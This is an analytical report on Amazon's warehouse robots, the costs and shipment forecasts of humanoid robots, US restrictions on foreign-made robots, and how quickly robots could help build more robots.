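Amazon's workforce has not shrunk so far. The table uses a Wall Street Journal analysis summarised by Shibu (2025) in *Amazon Now Employs Nearly as Many Robots as People in Its Warehouses*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*, and Amazon's own totals.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
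|---|---|---|
| Robots | 1 million (June 2025) | More than 1 million (October 2026) |
| Employees worldwide, including office staff | About 1.56 million (mid-2025) | About 1.58 million (end of 2025) |
| Average employees per site | Higher throughout the previous 15 years | 670 (2024) |
| Packages shipped per employee in a year | 175 (2015) | About 3,870 (2024) |
| Seasonal US hires | 250,000 (2025) | 300,000 (2026) |

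Amazon gives only a vague total for its robots. In October 2026, sixteen months after the company passed one million, chief executive Andy Jassy was still saying "more than one million." Koetsier (2026), in *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans*, thinks the number might be as high as 1.5 million. Amazon expects its fleet of robot arms to more than double during 2026. That growth matters more for jobs than the total does, because arms do the work that people now do at the stations.

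The twentyfold rise in packages per employee can't all be a gain in productivity. Amazon had about 230,000 employees in 2015, and 175 packages each would come to only 40 million, far fewer than it sold. The count probably covers only packages that Amazon delivered itself, and over those years it took over much of its delivery from outside carriers. Amazon's own estimate of a 25 per cent productivity gain at its newest warehouses is much more believable. The fall in employees per site is also ambiguous, because the average drops whenever Amazon opens small delivery sites.

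The nearly flat headcount is consistent with the leaked plan working, but one year is too short to tell. The extra seasonal hires suggest that it isn't working. So does Amazon's promise, reported by Chain Store Age in June 2026, of 25,000 warehouse jobs in Europe along with its new robots.

Some of the gain in output per worker may come from people working faster. When pods arrive without a break, employees no longer get a rest while walking between shelves. A study by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared Amazon's robotic warehouses with its conventional ones, partly using records from 2016 to 2019. Robotic sites had 40 per cent fewer severe injuries but 77 per cent more minor ones, such as strains, and the study found evidence that a faster pace contributed. According to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026), Amazon responds that its worldwide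 rate of recorded injuries improved by 43 per cent from 2019 to 2025. That figure doesn't separate robotic sites from the others, so it can't be used to test the study's findings.

In October 2025 Amazon presented Blue Jay, a set of ceiling-mounted robotic arms meant to speed up same-day orders. It shelved the project in January 2026 and moved the staff to other work, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Shelves Blue Jay Warehouse Robot Months After Its Debut* (2026). Blue Jay was expensive to make and complicated to install. Business News Orange County's *Amazon pulls the plug on 'Blue Jay' warehouse robot* (2026) reports that Amazon turned instead to Orbital, a modular system for smaller warehouses.

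In the spring of 2026, Amazon bought RIVR, which makes four-legged robots with wheels for carrying parcels to the door. Amazon had closed an earlier delivery-robot programme, Scout, in 2022, according to The Robot Report.

### Jobs that grow as Amazon adds robots

Amazon says its warehouses with advanced robots need 30 per cent more reliability, maintenance and engineering staff. JawaPos' *Amazon Kerahkan 1 Juta Robot di Gudang* (2026), citing Ars Technica, reports that the number of Amazon's robot maintenance technicians has grown by more than 30 per cent. Dresser says these jobs take more skill and pay better.

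A 30 per cent increase in maintenance staff may add few jobs, though. If a warehouse of 2,000 people had 100 maintenance staff, the increase would add 30 jobs. If robots also removed a tenth of the other 1,900 jobs, the site would lose 190. Amazon's executives have been inconsistent about how many jobs robots would remove. Its chief roboticist, Tye Brady, told Fortune (2025) that a warehouse would not end up with fewer employees after Vulcan arrived. The Boston Globe's *Amazon’s newest robot, made in Massachusetts, gains a sense of touch* said that Vulcan may mean fewer people loading pods, and quoted Dresser on the maintenance jobs that would come with it.

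Other new work requires less skill, such as checking items before the robots take them, collecting what they drop and handling the products they reject. Amazon also needs workers to make the robots, and is building factories in Austin, Texas, and Greenwood, Indiana. Spider's Web's *W Amazonie pracuje już milion robotów i 1,6 mln ludzi. Na razie* (2026) reports that the Indiana plant will cost more than $100 million and open by 2028.

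This suggests that a company can sharply cut the labour needed per item and still depend on people to keep its machines running. A site with fewer pickers and more technicians employs fewer people, but it may be harder to run without those who remain.

### Rebuilding the warehouse or copying the worker

Amazon mostly adapts its warehouses to robots and builds a different machine for each step, whereas humanoid makers want one machine that can work in places designed for people, which is also why carmakers are trying humanoids. A person stowing an item holds back the bin's band and the other contents with one hand while sliding the item in with the other. Because a robot hand that could do this would be very hard to build, Hudson and colleagues divided the job in Vulcan among a hook, a plank and a pair of conveyor belts. People are still faster inside the bin, but Vulcan's hook can open the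 bands while its arm fetches the item, so the overall speed is similar.

Vulcan is a compromise because it works with pods designed for human hands. It drops items most often because it fails to open the pods' elastic bands fully. This accounts for about a fifth of drops, although 60 per cent of attempts still succeed when the bands aren't fully open. Sequoia replaces the pods with containers that suit machines. *The Box Does Half the Picking*, by atomsfrontier, presents a smarter robot and an easier shelf as opposite solutions, which Amazon uses side by side.

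Redesigning a task around a specialised machine makes financial sense when the task repeats often enough. A machine that costs $1 million and lasts five years would cost about 12 cents an item if it stowed 224 items an hour for 20 hours a day, but $4,000 a repair if it mended 50 power lines a year. Amazon's experience with Blue Jay suggests that a specialised machine can be too expensive even for a company that can spread the cost over billions of identical movements.

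The same calculation explains why Amazon began testing a humanoid robot, Agility Robotics' Digit, in 2023. Digit moved empty totes in a building full of other machines. As in a car plant, a humanoid would have to do many small jobs to justify its cost. Repair work includes many such jobs, often in places that nobody can rebuild to suit robots.

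## What a humanoid robot costs, and how many are forecast

Whether a humanoid robot can pay for itself depends on what an hour of its work costs, but its list price and bill of materials get more publicity. The list price is what a customer pays for the robot alone, and the bill of materials is what the maker pays suppliers for its parts. Neither includes the cost of setting the robot up, repairing it or paying someone to monitor it.

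### List prices and the cost of parts

Few humanoids have a public price, and the cheapest are small or intended for homes. *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists Unitree's G1 at $13,500 and 1X's household robot at $499 a month to rent. The G1 is small and can't lift much, so it suits a laboratory better than a factory.

Companies that supply humanoids to factories usually negotiate prices in private, so the best guide is what the robots cost to make. A Bank of America report from March 2026, summarised in Lichtenberg's article, put this at $90,000 to $100,000 for a Western robot at the pilot stage. The bank estimated that the parts of a Chinese-made humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025 and expected them to cost less than $17,000 by 2030. The Western figure presumably includes the labour of building robots a few at a time, so the two aren't directly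 comparable. Morgan Stanley made a fairer comparison, estimating about $46,000 for a robot with a Chinese supply chain and $131,000 for one with parts from elsewhere, according to the German fund manager DJE.

*Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Roland Berger, projects the 2035 cost of parts for a full-sized "advanced" robot and for an "entry-level" one about the size of the G1.

| Parts | Advanced robot | Entry-level robot |
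|---|---|---|
| Actuators | $4,000 | $1,265 |
| Hands | $1,400 | $333 |
| Frame, computer, sensors, battery and other moving parts | About $5,130 | About $2,050 |
| Connectors and other small items | $440 | $230 |
| Total | $11,000 | $3,900 |

Actuators are the biggest single parts cost. Today they typically make up 40 to 60 per cent of the cost of parts, according to the research firm Gavekal Technologies, cited by KrASIA. Roland Berger forecasts a lower share for 2035, 36 per cent for the advanced robot, and thinks actuators must become 50 to 90 per cent cheaper before humanoids can sell in large numbers.

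Roland Berger expects the advanced robot to sell for $20,000 to $30,000, including the cost of training it, so parts would make up 37 to 55 per cent of the price. It expects the entry-level robot to cost $8,000 to $10,000. That is only about 25 to 40 per cent less than a G1 costs now, so most of the projected saving is in the large robots that could do factory work.

Hands wear out, so over time they cost more than their price in this table. Roland Berger reports that advanced hands last less than a year in volume use, and XPeng's chief executive expected a hand that tightens screws to last about a month. Replacing a $1,400 pair every month would cost $16,800 a year, more than all the robot's original parts.

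### What an hour of work costs

To find the cost of a human-equivalent hour, divide what the robot costs in a year by the hours of human work it does in that year:

cost per hour = (P/L + M + S) / (H × u × v)

P is the robot's price, L its life in years, M the yearly cost of maintenance and S the yearly cost of supervision. H is the robot's scheduled hours per year, u the fraction of those hours it actually works, and v its speed relative to a person.

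The inputs in this example are illustrative and don't come from any manufacturer. Suppose a robot costs $100,000, lasts four years, and needs $10,000 of maintenance and $15,000 of supervision a year. The yearly cost is $25,000 + $10,000 + $15,000 = $50,000. If the robot is scheduled for 6,000 hours a year (three eight-hour shifts on 250 days) and works 80 per cent of that time at half a person's speed, it does 6,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 2,400 hours of human work, at about $21 an hour. At full human speed it does 4,800 hours, at about $10 an hour.

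The supervision figure of $15,000 per robot allows for one person to look after 12 robots, because paying somebody $30 an hour to be present for all 6,000 hours costs $180,000. A kitting robot with a 96 per cent success rate needed slightly more supervision, at about one person for every ten robots.

| Change to the example | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|
| None | $21 |
| Robot works at full human speed | $10 |
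| Robot costs $50,000 instead of $100,000 | $16 |
| Robot lasts two years instead of four | $31 |
| One person looks after three robots instead of 12 | $40 |
| Plant runs one shift a day, with a third of the maintenance and supervision | $42 |

Price matters less than speed. A free robot working at half speed would cost as much per hour as a $100,000 robot working at full speed, because the free one still needs maintenance and supervision. If a worker costs an employer $30 an hour, the robot in the example saves money once it reaches about 35 per cent of human speed, or about 70 per cent if it works only a single shift.

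The formula leaves out electricity, installation and AI processing. Electricity would add only about 12 cents per hour of human work, given Figure 03's average draw of 460 watts and a price of 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Installation could add much more. If connecting the robot to the plant's other machines, checking its safety and training it for the job cost $50,000, that would add about $5 an hour over four years. BMW's stages of testing show that a humanoid doesn't avoid all of these costs. A robot that relies on a large model in the cloud also needs paid AI processing, which was by far the largest cost when Astra stood bottles upright for Robocurve.

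Roland Berger projects an operating cost of about $2 an hour. A $25,000 robot that lasts four years costs $6,250 a year, or $1.30 an hour over 4,800 working hours. That leaves 70 cents an hour, about $3,350 a year, for all maintenance and supervision, so the robot would have to run almost unattended, with hands that last far longer than today's. If it worked at half a person's speed, the work a person does in an hour would cost $4.

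At the other end, a household might give 1X's robot two hours of chores a day. At half a person's speed, that comes to 365 hours of human work a year. Although the robot is cheap, it is used so little that the rent alone comes to about $16 per hour of that work.

### Shipments so far, and the forecasts

Mogychyi reports an estimate from the bank UBS that makers sold no more than 2,200 humanoids worldwide in 2024. For 2025, NDTV's *China's Humanoid Robot Market Could Reach $15 Billion By 2030* (2026) gives the research firm Omdia's figure as around 13,000, while CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products* (2026) gives it as about 15,000. The Chinese companies Unitree and AgiBot each shipped more than 5,000, while Tesla and Figure shipped a few hundred or fewer.

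Those totals are a poor guide to how many humanoids do useful work. Roland Berger describes deployments as "measured in dozens rather than thousands". That description and Omdia's count could both be right if most of the robots went to laboratories, shows and shops. Semafor reports that cheap Chinese humanoids in the United States are almost solely for entertainment and research. The market research firm Interact Analysis found that most of the demand comes from subsidies, partnerships and small trials, according to Robotics 24/7's *Humanoid robot revenue to reach $15 billion by 2035*.

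The banks' forecasts for 2026 range from 30,000 to 90,000. A full count will have to wait until the year is over.

| Bank and date | Forecast for 2026 | Later forecast | Scope or main assumption | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, February 2026 | 30,000; 40,000 in the extreme case | Fastest growth in 2027–2028 | Depends on progress in industrial uses | Unchanged |
| Goldman Sachs, February 2026 | 51,000 | 76,000 in 2027 | Worldwide shipments | Unchanged |
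| Bank of America, March 2026 | 90,000 | 1.2 million in 2030 | Labour shortages and cheaper parts | None reported |
| Deutsche Bank, June 2026 | Nearly 50,000, about 40,000 of them in China | About 700,000 in 2030 | Falling Chinese prices and aggressive selling | Raised for 2026 to 2029 |
| Morgan Stanley, June 2026 | 50,000 in China | 446,000 in China in 2030 | Sales to customers only | 14,000 in January, then 28,000 |
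| Goldman Sachs, September 2026 | No figure reported | 6.5 million in 2035 | Worldwide output | 2030 forecast tripled |

The UBS forecast comes from iTiger's *UBS Predicts Humanoid Robot Demand to Reach 30,000 Units by 2026*, and Goldman Sachs's February forecast comes from Deep News' *Goldman Sachs on "Spring Festival Gala Robots"* (2026). The fullest account of Deutsche Bank's forecast is a machine translation by GMT8 Press, which inserts the name of a Chinese robot maker, Siasun, nearly everywhere the original must have said "robot". Mogychyi confirms Deutsche Bank's figure for 2026, but its figures for later years deserve some caution. Morgan Stanley's January forecast of 14,000 for China would have meant hardly any growth on the previous year. Its third forecast of the year, reported in Chen's *China's robot rush* (2026), was 3.6 times as high.

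Near-term forecasts have mostly been too low, but that doesn't make the distant ones reliable. Goldman Sachs is the best example because it has published some of its reasoning. Goldman Sachs (2024) raised its forecast for 2035 from $6 billion in sales to $38 billion, with 1.4 million robots. *Humanoid Robot*, the note by Du and Isayama behind this forecast, estimated demand of 1.1 to 3.5 million robots if humanoids took over 5 to 15 per cent of dangerous jobs and car manufacturing. By September 2026 the bank expected 6.5 million robots and $138 billion, according to Darth Sahara's (2026) *Goldman Sachs утроил прогноз по выпуску гуманоидных роботов к 2030 году*.

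The new forecast is nearly twice the top of the old range. Jobs in car plants and dangerous places could account for it only if humanoids took a much larger share of them than the old forecast assumed. Du and Isayama had included general factory work and household and elderly care only in their most optimistic scenario, and Goldman Sachs may now be including some of that demand. The implied average price also fell, from about $27,000 to $21,000 a robot.

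Forecasts of humanoid revenue in 2035 also differ by up to a factor of 50. Interact Analysis expects $15 billion, Goldman Sachs $138 billion, and Roland Berger $300 billion in its baseline and $750 billion if all goes well. Bank of America expects 3 billion humanoids by 2060, about 62 per cent of them in homes. That forecast depends on robots doing housework well and cheaply, which no maker has demonstrated.

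Banks also have a financial interest in humanoid robots, because they earn fees when robot companies list their shares and when clients trade them. Goldman Sachs runs a basket of Asian humanoid-robot stocks, and GMT8 Press reports that its trading desk called humanoids the clearest frontier for making money as AI moves into the physical world. Unitree was about to sell shares in Shanghai in August 2026, and Deutsche Bank listed such share sales among the reasons for faster growth. Consultancies such as Roland Berger sell advice to companies that want to enter the market. These interests don't prove that a forecast is wrong, and the banks' research departments are formally separate from their sales desks. But Interact Analysis, which sells research to the same industry, expects far less, which is a reason to treat the high figures as one end of a range.

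Even a high forecast for 2030 is small next to the workforce. If shipments rise steadily from 90,000 in 2026 to Bank of America's forecast of 1.2 million in 2030, makers will have shipped about 2.4 million humanoids by then. If each could do 2,400 hours of human work a year, together they could replace nearly 3 million full-time people, provided they could do the tasks. Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems. A single Tesla line running at its design capacity of a million a year would nearly double the shipments forecast for 2030, so the total depends heavily on whether Tesla meets its targets.

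### How far costs could fall

Manufacturing costs usually fall as companies gain experience. The experience curve assumes that unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative output, meaning everything built so far, doubles. For decades, the cost of solar panels fell by about 20 per cent per doubling. At that rate, a robot that costs $100,000 would cost $80,000 after one doubling, $64,000 after two and $33,000 after five. Five doublings require cumulative output to reach 32 times its starting level, which happens faster for a new product than for one already made in large numbers.

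Humanoids are a very new product, and the estimates for 2024 and 2025 total about 17,000 robots. Reaching Bank of America's forecast of 2.4 million would take about seven doublings. If costs fell by 20 per cent with each doubling, the parts in a Chinese humanoid would go from $35,000 to about $7,000. The bank expects a little under $17,000, which implies a fall of about 10 per cent per doubling.

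The bank's slower rate seems more realistic for parts. Factories have already made billions of battery cells and cameras for phones and cars, and a few million robots would hardly add to that experience. Custom actuators and hands have much more room to improve. Roland Berger says actuator costs need to fall by 50 to 90 per cent. If each doubling of cumulative output cut costs by 20 per cent, that would take three to ten doublings. Assembly could get cheaper as well if robots eventually help to build robots.

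Western makers have built fewer robots and could catch up fast. A company that has built 300 robots will have doubled its total output five times when it reaches 9,600, which is less than a year's output for Figure's first line at its design capacity. If costs kept falling 20 per cent with each doubling, a $95,000 robot would then cost about $31,000. However, the company would first have to sell thousands of robots at the high price or at a loss.

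When a robot's price falls, the cost of its work falls by a smaller percentage. If the $100,000 robot in the earlier example cost $33,000 and nothing else changed, its cost per hour of human work would fall from $21 to about $14. Further savings would have to come from better reliability and speed, which don't automatically improve as more robots are made.

### The money behind humanoid start-ups

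Investors put $0.7 billion into humanoid robotics in 2018 and $4.3 billion in 2025, according to Bank of America. If annual investment had grown at a steady rate between those years, the total would be about $16 billion. Roland Berger estimates total equity investment at approximately $10 billion, so either most of the money came in the later years or the two firms count different companies. Bank of America also found more than 50 companies building humanoids in January 2026, so the 2025 investment averages less than $90 million per company. Figure raised several times that amount, $675 million, in a single round in 2024.

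Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count after their first-quarter results. At that rate, they spend as much in five to eight days as investors have ever put into humanoid start-ups. Start-up funding leaves out what Tesla, Hyundai, Google and OpenAI spend on their own robots, so the comparison somewhat understates investment in robotics. Even so, the companies buying the most AI hardware could easily afford humanoids if they thought the robots were useful. At $100,000 each, a tenth of the $725 billion would buy 725,000 robots, nearly 50 times what the whole industry shipped in 2025. For now, the number of useful robots depends much more on hands, software and factories than on money.

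### The US restriction on foreign robots

On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must authorise most electronic devices before anyone can import or sell them, stopped authorising new foreign-made humanoids. The FCC's notice, *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), applies according to where a robot is made, so a humanoid made in Japan or Germany needs an exemption too, although many reports called this a ban on Chinese robots. The stated reasons were dependence on foreign suppliers and the risk that attackers could spy through the robots or take control of them.

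The rule covers any foreign mobile robot above about 2 kilograms that senses its surroundings, moves along the ground and connects wirelessly, according to IDC's *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026). That includes robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers but not fixed industrial arms. Shops can still import and sell models the FCC authorised earlier, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). Ma (2026), in *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*, reports that Unitree's main current products are still on sale but that its future models may not be allowed into the US. The restriction therefore gives Unitree no direct reason to raise the price of a G1. However, the FCC can also revoke old authorisations, according to The Standard's *Trump administration bans new Chinese humanoid robots, to protect US AI buildout*.

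The effect on American makers could be larger. A robot counts as domestic only if its maker builds it in the United States and American components make up more than 65 per cent of its total component cost, a threshold that rises to 75 per cent in 2029, according to Cleary Trade Watch (2026). If a robot's parts cost $50,000, the foreign ones must cost less than $17,500 in total. The actuators alone typically cost $20,000 to $30,000, so a maker that imports all of them fails the test whatever else it buys. American start-ups told reporters that the threshold is nearly impossible to meet now, and some employees have reportedly carried parts from China in their luggage to keep prototypes running, according to Digital Trends' *The US is trying to kick foreign robots out*.

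As a rough guide to what the rule could cost, Morgan Stanley estimates that a robot built without a Chinese supply chain costs $85,000 more than one built with it. If a maker passed all of that on to customers, an hour of human work by the robot in the earlier example would cost about $9 more. The true increase should be smaller at first because the rule allows some Chinese parts, but parts from Japan or Germany also count as foreign. Jeff Burnstein, who heads the trade group Association for Advancing Automation, also expects costs to rise, KrASIA reports. His group found Unitree machines in 28 of the 31 American-led research papers it reviewed that used humanoids or four-legged robots.

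Some American companies welcome the rule. Agility Robotics expects it to eventually protect American makers from cheaper Chinese competition, and a Morningstar analyst told CBS News much the same. Such protection helps makers by letting them charge customers more. Unitree's main US distributor, RoboStore, now plans to make its own robots on Long Island, according to Ars Technica's *US distributor of China's most popular humanoid robots pivots after US ban* (2026). Peter Cowhey, a former FCC official, told Nikkei Asia that the policy was "incoherent" because it had no mechanism for replacing Chinese products with American ones.

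IDC modelled a worst case in which the restriction lasts until 2030. US humanoid shipments would be 41 per cent below its earlier forecast in 2027 and 58 per cent below it in 2030, and revenue in 2030 would be nearly four fifths lower than expected. Those figures imply that the average humanoid sold in the United States would bring in about half as much as IDC had expected. This is probably because buyers would be left mostly with small, older Chinese models that already have authorisation, while American makers would not yet be producing large robots in volume. IDC doesn't expect them to do so before the end of 2028, a year after Tesla's own target date. The restriction could therefore raise the price of a capable humanoid while lowering the average price of the robots sold.

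Exemptions may reduce these effects. The Department of War can approve foreign robots whose makers present a plan to move production to the United States. According to Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* (2026), the first two approvals went to Husqvarna, a Swedish maker of robotic lawnmowers, and ANSCER Robotics, an Indian maker of warehouse robots. The law firm's later article, *Robotics Proclamation Adds Urgency To FCC Conditional Approval Planning* (2026), mentions several more approvals but none for a humanoid. It also describes President Trump's proclamation of 28 October, which ordered trade talks on robots and their components and raised the possibility of tariffs if the talks fail. Tariffs on components would raise costs even for makers that assemble their robots in the United States.

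## Robots that build robots

Sam Altman has suggested that humanoid robots might help make more robots, and several humanoid makers now say theirs do or will. In the cases companies have described, the robots mostly carry parts, while people, fixed robot arms and specialised machines do the assembly. Assembly is also a small share of the labour needed to make a robot, with much more going into mining the materials and manufacturing the parts.

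### What the robots do on the line

The Chinese company UBTECH opened a plant in Liuzhou, in southern China, on 12 September 2026 under the slogan "robots making robots". Two of its wheeled models, the Cruzr Y1 and Cruzr S2, unstack pallets, load parts and move them around the plant alongside human staff, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes as "Robots Making Robots" Takes Shape* (2026). For final assembly, UBTECH uses collaborative arms (industrial arms that can work safely next to people), power-assisted lifting devices, driverless carts and rotating worktables (曹, *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf*, 2026). UBTECH hasn't disclosed how much of the work its own robots do, but Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu* reports that special machines, arms and people still do a large part of the precise assembly.

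Sözcü also reports that one humanoid contains more than 2,000 screws of various types, which would take a person about five and a half hours to drive at ten seconds each. The division of work makes sense because that much repetition would soon wear out a humanoid's hand, whereas a screwdriver on a fixed arm can run for years.

UBTECH designed the line to finish a robot every ten minutes and more than 10,000 a year. Each robot spends far longer than ten minutes in the plant. The final test alone takes more than four hours, so at full pace at least 24 robots would be under test at any moment. Making 10,000 robots would take about 1,670 hours, or one eight-hour shift a day for 208 days. UBTECH could therefore double output by adding a second daily shift, if it had the parts and the customers. It sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, about twenty times as many as a year earlier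 but less than a fifth of what the Liuzhou plant could make in that time.

Figure planned to use humanoids to help build other humanoids at BotQ, its factory in California, which The Robot Report covered in March 2025. In *BotQ*, Figure promised that this would happen the same year. The robots would assemble key components and carry goods between stations, which would spare Figure from installing conveyor belts. In a 2026 update, Figure reported that it had delivered more than 350 Figure 03 robots and raised its pace from one a day to one an hour. It listed research, data collection, housework and commercial projects as uses for these robots, but not building other robots. If Figure had kept its promise, it would probably have said so in a post about production.

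The automation Figure does describe is more ordinary. One machine puts a measured amount of grease into gearboxes, and a robot picks up, scans and tests battery cells. The production lines have more than 150 workstations. Just over 80 per cent of robots pass the final tests first time, so at one robot an hour somebody has to find and fix a fault about every five or six hours. Even if BotQ ran day and night at that pace, it would make 8,760 robots a year, short of its design capacity of 12,000. The Russian blog post *Новые человекоподобные роботы Figure 03 впервые самостоятельно покинули свой завод-изготовитель* gives BotQ's total output so far as 1,000 robots.

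Agility and Apptronik planned to start their robots on simpler jobs. Agility Robotics' *Opening RoboFab* (2023) describes a plan for Digit to move, load and unload totes at the company's new factory in Salem, Oregon, much as it does for customers. The factory would employ more than 500 people at full capacity. Jabil, a contract manufacturer, has agreed to make Apptronik's Apollo humanoid once it is ready for series production, and will use an unspecified number of Apollos in its own plants. heise online's *Apptronik* reports that these robots will begin by carrying parts and doing simple, repetitive tasks such as sorting, and that Apptronik wants Apollo to build more Apollos in the long term.

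Musk has a similar vision for Optimus, according to Xataka On's *Figure Develops a System for Large-Scale Production of Humanoid Robots*. But Tesla plans to send its first robots to the Optimus Academy for practice, and it hasn't reported that any are working on the Optimus production line.

For decades, FANUC has used its own industrial arms to help build others, and it still employs people to maintain the machines.

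### XPeng's robot that walked off the line

In September 2026 XPENG (2026) announced that the first IRON humanoid from its new production line had walked off the line by itself. This is reasonable evidence that the line can produce a complete robot, because the legs, battery, joint sensors and balance software all had to work together. In *XPeng commissions production line for IRON humanoid robot*, Humanoid Guide considers an operating line firmer evidence that a company intends to manufacture than another prototype.

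The walk proves little, because developers can train a walking controller in simulation and copy it onto every robot they make. Stuff, a technology magazine, says walking is "not much of a feat" once a robot has its basic operating system. Walking also doesn't test IRON's hands, which account for 42 of its 76 degrees of freedom. Figure released a similar video of a group of Figure 03 robots leaving BotQ and heading for a pedestrian crossing, but didn't say whether people were steering them.

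We also can't tell from the walk who built the robot. XPeng says it has automated more than 80 per cent of the line's "core processes", but Humanoid Guide points out that it didn't say which processes, or give the line's capacity, cycle time, yield or cost. The share of processes that are automated can be very different from the share of work. Suppose a line has 20 processes and machines do 16 of them, each of which would take a person 15 minutes. If the other four, such as threading cables through a wrist, take a person three hours each, machines do 80 per cent of the processes but only a quarter of the work.

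XPeng doesn't claim that IRON robots work on the line, and it still plans to start them in jobs such as guiding tours. Humanoid Guide, citing the news site Electrek, reports that XPeng eventually aims to build more than 1,000 robots a month and a million a year by 2030, but one finished robot is little evidence that it can reach either target.

### Why automating assembly saves so little labour

Final assembly means joining finished parts into a robot and testing it. Agility's plan for RoboFab suggests this takes roughly 100 hours of labour per robot, assuming 500 people each work 2,000 hours a year and together make 10,000 robots. That figure includes the time of staff who aren't on the line.

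Upstream labour is harder to count because it is spread across hundreds of companies. Bank of America estimated that the parts for a Chinese humanoid cost $35,000. If a third of that went on wages, at an average of $13 an hour across all the suppliers, it would pay for about 900 hours of work. Both the share and the wage are guesses, so the 900 hours is plausible but only illustrative.

If a robot took 1,000 hours of human work in total, with 100 in assembly and 900 upstream, robots that did all the assembly would cut human labour per robot by only 10 per cent. If robots only carried parts around the factory, and that took 20 of the 100 assembly hours, the saving would be 2 per cent. To halve the human work, robots would have to do all the assembly and 400 of the upstream hours.

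A robot maker can also move work between its suppliers and its own factories without reducing the total. Figure assembles its own actuators, hands and batteries, bringing in-house some work that suppliers might otherwise do. The company says it did this instead of relying on contract manufacturers, and that it still buys individual components from suppliers worldwide.

Simpler parts may save more labour than humanoids working on the assembly line. Some parts of Figure 02 spent more than a week on a computer-controlled cutting machine, and Figure says moulds can now produce them in under 20 seconds. A toolmaker still has to make each mould. If that took 500 hours, it would add 18 seconds per part over 100,000 parts, but half an hour per part over 1,000. The saving therefore depends on making many robots without changing the design. Tesla is still redesigning Optimus's hand, and each change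 could require new moulds.

Upstream work is also far more varied than assembly.

| Input | What people and machines do | Where it mainly comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Motors | Wind copper coils, fit magnets to rotors | Many makers, especially in China |
| Precision gears and screws | Cut, harden and grind steel to within thousandths of a millimetre | Japan, China, Germany and Switzerland |
| Magnets | Separate rare earths, press and heat metal powder | China |
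| Chips | Print circuits on silicon, then cut, test and package it | Taiwan and South Korea |
| Battery cells | Coat thin metal foils, wind or stack them, fill and charge the cells | China, South Korea and Japan |
| Machine tools | Cast heavy frames, grind guide rails, align the machine | Japan, Germany, China and Switzerland |
| Mined metals | Dig, crush and refine ore | Copper from Chile, lithium from Australia, rare earths from China |

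Robots and other machines already do much of this work, such as coating battery foils, and the remaining workers mostly set up, supply and repair the machines. A humanoid that can carry a box to an assembly station may not be able to do any of these jobs.

### How fast robots could multiply if they did everything

Suppose, at the other extreme, that robots could do all 1,000 hours. The robot in the cost example did 2,400 human-equivalent hours of work a year, enough to build 2.4 more robots. If every robot worked only on making robots, and each new one joined in as soon as it was finished, their number N would grow according to

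dN/dt = 2.4N.

The doubling time is then ln 2 divided by 2.4, which is 0.29 years, or about three and a half months. A thousand robots would become about 11,000 within a year.

Real growth would be slower, partly because robots wear out and break, and other robots would spend time repairing them instead of building. If repairs took a fifth of all robot time, each robot would build 1.92 others a year instead of 2.4, and doubling would take 4.3 months.

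Lead times matter more, because adding workers doesn't make steel harden faster, and a chip spends two or three months in a fab. If a robot starts its job half a year after the work of building it, then the robots arriving today were built by the smaller fleet that existed half a year ago. The yearly growth rate, r, then satisfies r = 2.4e^(−r/2), which gives 1.27 and a doubling time of about six and a half months.

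The need for factories probably slows growth more. Agility began construction of RoboFab in 2022, planned to open it in late 2023, and expected capacity for only hundreds of robots in the first year. Somebody also has to build the gear plants, machine tools and mines that supply such a factory. Suppose it takes 2,000 hours of work to build enough of all this for the industry to make one more robot a year. Robots then have to divide their time between making robots and adding capacity, so 2,400 = 1,000r + 2,000r². The growth rate r falls to 0.87, and doubling takes nine and a half months.

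| What slows growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5 months |
| Repairs take a fifth of robot time | 4.3 months |
| Half a year from the work to a working robot | 6.5 months |
| 2,000 hours to add capacity for one more robot a year | 9.5 months |
| All of the last three | About 13 months |

The inputs are illustrative, but delays and factories slow growth much more than repairs do. The robots could work faster than in the example, which would speed up everything except the delays. Materials also limit growth, since refineries need mined ore and new mines often take more than ten years to open. Most owners would rather use their robots to serve paying customers than to make more robots.

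The calculation changes greatly if people still have to do a small part of the work. Suppose robots did 950 of the 1,000 hours needed to build each robot and people did the other 50, perhaps setting up gear-grinding machines or tracing faults. Building 10 million robots a year, Tesla's target for Texas, would then take 500 million hours of human work, or 250,000 full-time jobs. The number of robots could grow only as fast as companies could recruit and train those workers. This is Timothy Lee's point about the last few per cent of a job, and it seems to be the strongest reason to doubt that robots will soon multiply by themselves. The objection is weaker if the human share is smaller. At one hour per robot, 5,000 workers would be enough.

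### Gears, screws and magnets

Figure says that humanoids, unlike most other products, have no well-established supply chain of companies making ready-built modules. It designed almost the whole robot itself, including the motors and sensors, but still had to buy more than three dozen kinds of goods. Many of these require unusual processes, such as motor winding or precise optics. Before it could speed up production, Figure had to check parts from hundreds of suppliers.

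Precision gears are among the hardest parts to replace. Many robot joints use a strain wave gear, in which a thin steel cup flexes slightly with every turn of the motor so that its teeth engage those of a rigid ring around it. This gives a high gear ratio in a small space with almost no play, but the cup has to survive millions of flexes without cracking. Harmonic Drive Systems of Japan dominated this market for decades, and Leaderdrive of China now competes with it. Linear actuators like Tesla's often need planetary roller screws, whose threads take a long time to grind. Few companies make the grinding machines, so a gear maker that wants to expand may have to wait for their makers to increase production.

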